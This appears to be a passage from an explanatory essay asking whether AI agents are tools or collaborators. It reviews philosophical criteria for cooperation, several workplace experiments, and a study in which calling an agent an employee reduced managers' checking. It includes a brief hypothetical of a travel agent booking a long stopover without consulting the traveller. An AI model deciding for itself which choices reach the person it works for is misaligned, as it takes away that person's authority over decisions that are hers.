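Collaboration requires more than a shared goal. The philosopher Michael Bratman described "shared cooperative activity" in 1992, and Hoffman (2003), in *A Reading of Michael E. Bratman's Shared Cooperative Activity*, lists its three features: the partners respond to each other, are committed to the joint activity, and are committed to supporting each other in it. Their plans must also mesh. In Bratman's example, two people intend to paint a house together, but one plans to paint it all red and the other all blue, so they aren't yet cooperating. *Shared Agency in Modest Sociality* sets out conditions from his later account, adding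 that each person's intention depends on the other's and that both know these conditions are met.

In 2004, Gary Klein and four colleagues set out more practical engineering requirements for making automation a "team player". Each partner must be able to predict and redirect the other, and both must maintain the shared knowledge that their work depends on. They must also agree, often without saying so, to work together and keep the coordination from breaking down.

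The invoice agent meets some of these conditions:

| Condition | Does the invoice agent meet it? |
|---|---|
| Each responds to the other | Mostly. If the manager asks for a missing document, it requests one |
| Their plans mesh | Yes, if its routing fits the way she wants to approve payments |
| Each supports the other's part | Partly. It chases paperwork, but wouldn't notice that she has 300 invoices to approve |
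| Each can predict the other | Partly. A new model from the vendor could change its recommendations overnight |
| Each can redirect the other | Partly. She can reject a packet, and it can only recommend that she think again |
| They share the relevant knowledge | Not reliably. Its memo left out the new bank details |
| Each is committed to the joint activity | No |

The last answer is the most debatable. Bratman explains intentions by their function. Someone who intends to paint a house has decided to do it, doesn't keep reconsidering, and works out the steps. An agent that sticks to a plan for several hours does something similar, so it may have intentions in a thin sense.

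But Heath Ledger's plans don't depend on the manager's the way a partner's would. If she lost interest in paying suppliers, the agent would keep preparing packets. The philosopher Margaret Gilbert sets a stricter standard, under which people who act together owe it to each other to do their parts. Others can fairly reproach a colleague who walks out halfway through a job, but Heath Ledger doesn't let anyone down if the firm switches it off halfway through an invoice.

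By these definitions, Heath Ledger is a tool that behaves in some ways like a good team player. People who call such agents collaborators think this behavior matters more than their lack of commitment.

### The case for collaborators

Whether or not an agent has commitments, it changes how people divide their work when it starts work unprompted, adjusts to its partner and does what a colleague would otherwise do. Calling an agent a tool can also hide its influence, because people who believe they are only using a tool have little reason to ask what it favours. Most of the Greenfields analysts followed the agent's randomly assigned preferences, yet about half rated the final recommendation as more their own than the agent's.

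*The Cybernetic Teammate* (Dell'Acqua, Ayoubi and colleagues, 2026) provides good evidence that AI can supply some of what a teammate contributes. In the experiment, 791 professionals at the consumer goods company Procter & Gamble spent a day developing product ideas for their own business units. The researchers randomly assigned them to work alone or in pairs, and with or without a chat tool built on OpenAI's GPT-4. Each pair had one person from research and development and one from the commercial side. Experts scored the proposals without knowing which group they came from.

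| Compared with one person without AI | Quality (standard deviations) | Increase in positive emotions (standard deviations) | Extra words |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two people without AI | +0.24 | +0.27 | +30 |
| One person with AI | +0.37 | +0.46 | +505 |
| Two people with AI | +0.39 | +0.64 | +544 |

One person with AI did about as well as two people without it. If scores follow a bell curve, a gain of 0.37 standard deviations would lift an average proposal above about 64% of those from people working alone without AI. The AI also seems to have supplied some of the expertise a partner would have brought. Among people working alone without AI, researchers proposed more technical ideas and commercial staff proposed more commercial ones. That difference disappeared among people who had AI.

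The AI was less useful for choosing between ideas. Everyone came up with five ideas and developed one. Pairs without AI picked their best idea about half the time, compared with about 37% for participants with AI. Participants with AI still finished with better proposals because their initial ideas were better. Their proposals were more than twice as long, which may have impressed the judges. Pairs with AI scored higher than pairs without it, but that difference could be due to chance (p = 0.24).

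This AI responded only when people prompted it, so it had very little initiative. It replaced part of a colleague's contribution without meeting most of the conditions for collaboration, much as a dishwasher replaces a person washing plates.

Ju and Aral (2025), in *Collaborating with AI Agents*, tested an AI agent that was closer to a teammate. They randomly paired 2,234 people with either another person or the agent, which ran on OpenAI's GPT-4o, and gave them 40 minutes to make advertisements for a think tank's annual report. Every ten seconds, the software prompted the agent to decide whether to act, for example by sending a message, rewriting the text or generating an image. The agent could do everything its human partner could except submit an advertisement, so the human kept final approval.

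People with an AI partner submitted 50% more advertisements per person than people with a human partner, although the human pairs submitted more in total. On a seven-point scale, raters scored the AI pairs' text 0.32 points higher and their images 0.14 points lower. Ju and Aral then ran about 2,000 of the advertisements on the social network X, where people saw them 4.9 million times. They found no overall difference in clicks or costs between the two kinds of pair. The AI pairs' text was more alike, which could be a problem for a firm that wants a range of ideas.

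People paired with the agent sent 56% more messages than people paired with another person, and more of their messages concerned the task. They also made 73% fewer edits to the text themselves. After they praised the agent's work, its share of the writing rose by 6.6 percentage points within a few minutes. Praise between two people had no such effect. Ju and Aral think people were discovering what the agent did well and then giving it more of that work.

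People who focused on the task with the agent produced more and better advertisements, while those who chatted socially did worse. In pairs of people, however, social messages were associated with higher output. So the agent that came closest to being a teammate seems to have worked best with people who mostly gave it instructions. These findings are only correlations, since participants chose how to talk to their partners, and those already good at using AI may have been more direct.

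### The case for tools

Those who prefer "tool" can accept all these results. They mainly argue that only people can commit to a result and answer for it, and that talk of teams makes this easy to forget. Victoria Groom and Clifford Nass argued in 2007 that robots lack the humanlike mental models and sense of self that people rely on when they trust a teammate. They wanted designers to look for ways robots could complement people, rather than assume a robot could take a person's place in a team.

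In *Human-Centered AI* (2022), the computer scientist Ben Shneiderman argues that designers who set out to build a teammate tend to copy people and neglect what computers do better. A colleague might tell the manager that an invoice "looks a bit high", while software can show her every price the supplier has charged in five years, with the new one marked in red. She can then judge the price herself instead of deciding how far to trust the colleague's impression.

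The argument from accountability is strong for employees, who can explain a mistake, apologise, learn from a warning and lose a bonus. Heath Ledger's performance review can lead the firm to change the agent's instructions, but it gives the agent no reason to be more careful next time.

The argument is weaker when applied to collaboration in general. A four-year-old who helps her father lay the table is cooperating with him, though nobody would hold her responsible for a broken plate. Collaborators therefore don't have to be able to answer for the result, but a firm can hand responsibility only to a colleague who can.

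The label "tool" can also mislead. The bankers who had to defend loan decisions they couldn't change weren't using the underwriting software as a tool in any ordinary sense, because they hadn't set the goals it served and couldn't stop using it.

### A role for each decision

A third view is that one word can't describe everything an agent does, so a firm should decide on its role separately for each decision. Heath Ledger might have these roles:

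| Decision | Agent's role | Person's role |
|---|---|---|
| Does the invoice match an order? | Decides | Checks a random sample |
| Should the firm accept a disputed price? | Presents the case for each option | Decides |
| Are the new bank details genuine? | Blocks the payment | Phones the supplier on a number the firm already had |

The phone call would probably have prevented the £40,000 fraud. *Intelligent AI Delegation* (2026) notes that critical tasks may need more accurate oversight, at a higher cost. A firm can afford a phone call about every changed bank account, but probably not about every invoice.

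The roles can also change over time. *Adaptive AI Delegation under Uncertainty* (2026) proposes a rule that adjusts an AI system's authority according to the quality of the evidence and the risk of acting on it. In the paper's tests, the system's authority changed as its forecasts became more accurate, but hardly changed when only its stated confidence varied. Accuracy is a sensible basis for expanding an agent's authority, because a vendor can make an agent sound more certain more easily than it can give the agent a good record on the firm's own invoices.

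The drawback is that people have to remember which role applies. Some users already misjudge when they need to take over from an agent, and a manager with a different arrangement for each of 40 kinds of decision would probably make more mistakes than one with a single rule. A firm might do better with three or four roles that everyone can remember.

### When the agent calls on people

All three views assume that people give the agent its role. *Human Tool* (Tang, Peng and colleagues, 2026) reverses this. In the paper, the agent runs the work and calls on a person when it needs one, much as it would call on a calculator or a database.

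Before the session, the person fills in a questionnaire about her abilities, knowledge and preferences, and the decisions that need her approval. The agent then breaks the task into steps and calls on her when a step needs her judgement, creativity or permission, or information only she has. Tang and colleagues say that "tool" here describes how the work is coordinated and doesn't reduce the person's authority or responsibility.

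Tang and colleagues give a 2024 analysis by Vaccaro and colleagues as the reason for their approach. The analysis, which covered earlier studies, found that having people and AI work together tended to improve results when people were better than the AI at a task, but often made them worse when the AI was better. Tang and colleagues suspect that people hinder the work when they coordinate tasks that the AI could coordinate better.

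Tang and colleagues compared agent-led and human-led work in an experiment with 32 people. Half planned a trip and half outlined a story. Each person did one 15-minute task with the agent in charge and another in which they led the work and asked the AI for help, as is usual. Both versions used GPT-4o. They report better performance when the agent was in charge, and less mental effort on the kind of task where AI has the advantage. The experiment was small, and participants did not have to take the trips they planned.

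None of the three views fits the arrangement easily. The agent takes the initiative and adjusts to its partner, as a collaborator should, but it treats her as a resource to use when needed, so the relationship is barely a partnership. Those who call agents tools can reply that she remains responsible, but it would be strange to call her the user of something that decides when to consult her.

Setting roles for each decision doesn't fully solve the problem either, because the agent has to recognise which decision it is facing. Suppose a traveller wants to make every trade-off between cost and comfort herself. The agent books a cheap flight with a five-hour stopover without asking her, because it treats the choice as a matter of staying within budget. She had formal authority over the choice, but the agent controlled whether it reached her. She could protect herself with a rule that doesn't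 depend on the agent's interpretation, such as having the booking system refuse any stopover longer than two hours without her approval.

### An employee called ALEX-3

Wiles and colleagues surveyed 1,261 managers in finance and human resources. Of these, 31% said that their leaders presented AI as an employee or teammate, and 23% said that their firm listed AI agents on an organisation or workflow chart.

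The researchers then tested whether the label changes how managers review work. In January 2026, they gave managers 20 minutes to find errors in five documents. All finance managers got the same budgets, and all human resources managers got the same job descriptions. The researchers randomly assigned each manager to read that the manager had drafted the documents with an AI tool, that an AI employee called ALEX-3 had drafted them, or that a human employee called Alex had. They analysed 813 managers after excluding people who failed an attention check.

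They measured accuracy with the F1 score, which combines precision (the share of a manager's flags that marked real errors) with recall (the share of the errors that she found):

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

Suppose the documents contain 20 errors and a manager flags 12 passages, 8 of which contain real errors. Her precision is 8/12, or 67%, her recall is 8/20, or 40%, and her F1 score is 0.5. She can't get a high score by flagging everything, because her precision would drop sharply.

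Managers could also ask for another review, and nearly all did when it was free. The researchers had expected most to do so and had planned a second offer, under which a manager who asked for a review gained three tickets if she had found fewer than half of the errors and lost three if she had found more. Finally, managers divided 100 points of responsibility for the documents among themselves, their team, the firm's leaders and the AI system.

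| | All managers: effect of "AI employee" | Firms with agents on charts: result with "AI tool" | Firms with agents on charts: effect of "AI employee" |
|---|---|---|---|
| F1 score | 0.00 | 0.44 | −0.07 |
| Errors found | 0 points | 37% | −7 points |
| Flags that were right | −3 points | 70% | −8 points |
| Asked for another review, with the reward | +3 points | 50% | +22 points |
| Responsibility given to herself | −2 points | 51 | −9 points |
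| Responsibility given to the AI | +3 points | 19 | +8 points |

Across all managers, the label had no statistically significant effect. But managers whose firms already listed agents on organization charts found fewer errors when they believed an AI employee had written the documents. Wiles and colleagues think the label matters only where it is credible. Managers whose firms have never listed an agent may see "AI employee" as a marketing term.

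In HCAMag's *The hidden cost of calling your AI agent an employee*, Wiles uses the example of a spreadsheet to explain the effect. People usually blame themselves for a mistake in their spreadsheet, but if they called the spreadsheet Steve, they might start to think that Steve had made the mistake. Wiles describes the extra requests for review as "kicking it down the road".

That judgement may be too harsh. Most managers found fewer than half of the errors, so asking for help was usually the right decision under the reward scheme. At firms with agents on their organisation charts, managers did worse work under the employee label, but the label raised the share who made the right decision about asking for help from about 51% to about 68%.

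The extra reviews could make up for the missed errors. Suppose each request for help brings a second reviewer who finds 37% of the remaining errors. When the AI is labeled a tool, the manager finds 37% of the errors and asks for help half the time, so together they find about 49%. When it is labeled an employee, she finds 30% and asks 72% of the time, which also gives about 49%. But the firm must pay for 22 more reviews per 100 managers. The total will be lower if the second reviewer also checks less carefully, either because an AI employee wrote the document or because a manager has already read it.

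### The accountability wedge

When managers thought Alex was human, they gave an average of 35 of the 100 points to their team and none to an AI system. This can make sense because the team includes Alex, who can explain a mistake and face consequences. Nobody can discipline ALEX-3, so the points given to it are part of the gap that Wiles and colleagues call the accountability wedge.

The label widens this gap, which exists even without it. At firms that list AI agents on their org charts, managers gave the AI 19 points when it was labeled a tool and about 27 when it was labeled an employee. Krass, in *Adding AI to the Org Chart?*, quotes a manager whose firm had named its agent Kevin. After an error, people there asked, "Why did Kevin make a mistake?" when it would have been better to ask who had checked Kevin's work.

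The wedge can also harm the manager. In the earlier checking example, a reviewer loses 100 from each error that gets through, and she checks when the agent's error rate is above 6.25%. Suppose the employee label makes her feel 18% less responsible, equivalent to a fall from 51 points to 42, and she acts as if she would lose only 82 per error, though she would still lose 100. She then checks only when the error rate is above about 7.6%. If the agent's error rate is 7%, she stops checking, and the share of cases that pass with errors rises from 1.4% to 7%.

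The experiment doesn't show that feeling less responsible caused managers to miss errors. They divided up the responsibility after reviewing the documents, so some may have blamed the AI because they knew they had done badly.

### How far to trust a subgroup

The results for firms with agents on charts come from only about 190 managers, or just over 60 for each label, if 23% of the 813 managers worked at such firms. The effect on the F1 score differed by 0.084 between the two kinds of firm, with a 95% confidence interval from about 0.01 to 0.16, so the true difference could be large or close to zero. The evidence is stronger for the increase in requests for review and weaker for the shift in responsibility.

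It also matters whether the researchers planned to look at this group before they saw the results. The abstract of the trial's registration, *AI Framing and Review Behavior* (Bedard, 2026), lists the main outcomes but doesn't mention organisation charts. However, Wiles and colleagues have a theory that predicts this difference, and they found no similar pattern when they divided managers by daily AI use, technology industry or firm size. A second experiment that recruited only managers from firms with AI agents on their organisation charts would be more convincing.

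Even if the effect is real, the org charts may not be the cause. Managers were randomly assigned to labels but not to firms. Those at firms that list agents on their org charts were more often below director level (43%, versus 30% elsewhere). Less senior managers might react differently to an AI employee wherever they work, so removing ALEX-3 from the chart wouldn't necessarily make them more careful.

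The tool and ALEX-3 also differed in familiarity. The manager had recently started using the tool, while ALEX-3 had been on her team for six months, and she might reasonably check a familiar assistant less. But the human Alex had been there as long as ALEX-3, and managers at these firms didn't become less accurate when they reviewed Alex's work, so familiarity alone probably doesn't explain the result.

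Some accounts leave out these limits. BCG's *Why You Shouldn’t Treat AI Agents Like Employees* (2026), a summary from the consulting firm that employs several of the researchers, reports that managers found 18% fewer errors but doesn't say that this applied only to a subgroup. Krass writes that managers were most careful when they thought a person had done the work, but across the whole sample their F1 scores were almost identical with the human and tool labels. His claim that treating agents as employees erodes trust comes from the survey, in which managers whose leaders called AI a teammate had less trust in how the firm would use it. In the experiment, the label had no clear effect on managers' worries about their jobs.

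### What it is, how to build it and what to call it

What an agent is, how a firm should design it and what the firm should call it are separate questions, though people often expect one word to settle all three. An agent that does a teammate's work isn't necessarily a teammate. In the Procter & Gamble experiment, AI matched some of a teammate's output, but that doesn't give it a teammate's commitments. Even if an agent had those commitments, that wouldn't be enough reason to put it on the organisation chart, because calling it an employee could make its manager less careful.

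Whether the agent is a tool or a collaborator depends on conditions like Bratman's, and today's invoice agent is a tool by that standard. The answer could change if agents became able to make commitments and bear the consequences of breaking them.

A firm can design an agent well without deciding whether it is a tool or a collaborator. An agent is more useful when it is predictable, accepts correction and tells its manager what it has changed, whether or not anyone thinks of it as a partner. The conditions Klein and colleagues set work better as a list of features to build than as a test of whether the agent belongs to the team.

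Most of the apparent disagreement over how to manage agents is about what to call them. *Create an Onboarding Plan for AI Agents* (Fuller, 2026) recommends treating agents more like employees, with defined roles, clear boundaries, regular evaluation and people who remain responsible for oversight. According to Fortune (2026), Matthew Kropp, who worked on the labelling experiment, warns against calling agents employees but also wants clearly defined roles. A firm can follow both recommendations by giving its invoice agent a written list of tasks and a monthly test, and calling it "the invoice software".

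The tool label seems the safer choice on present evidence. In the experiment, the employee label didn't make managers more eager to adopt AI, though about 90% were already eager, so there was little room for an increase. Only about a third of those who saw the tool label were comfortable putting AI agents on the org chart. A firm that has already named its agent might reasonably keep the name, since most managers in the experiment reviewed ALEX-3's work just as well as they reviewed a tool's.

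Wiles advises that a named person own every agent and answer for its mistakes. The experiment suggests that a reporting line isn't enough to ensure this. ALEX-3 was the manager's direct report, yet managers at firms with agents on their org charts still gave it about a quarter of the responsibility. The firm would probably have to tell the manager, before she opens the first document, that she will answer for any error she misses. Researchers could test this by adding that warning to half of the ALEX-3 instructions.
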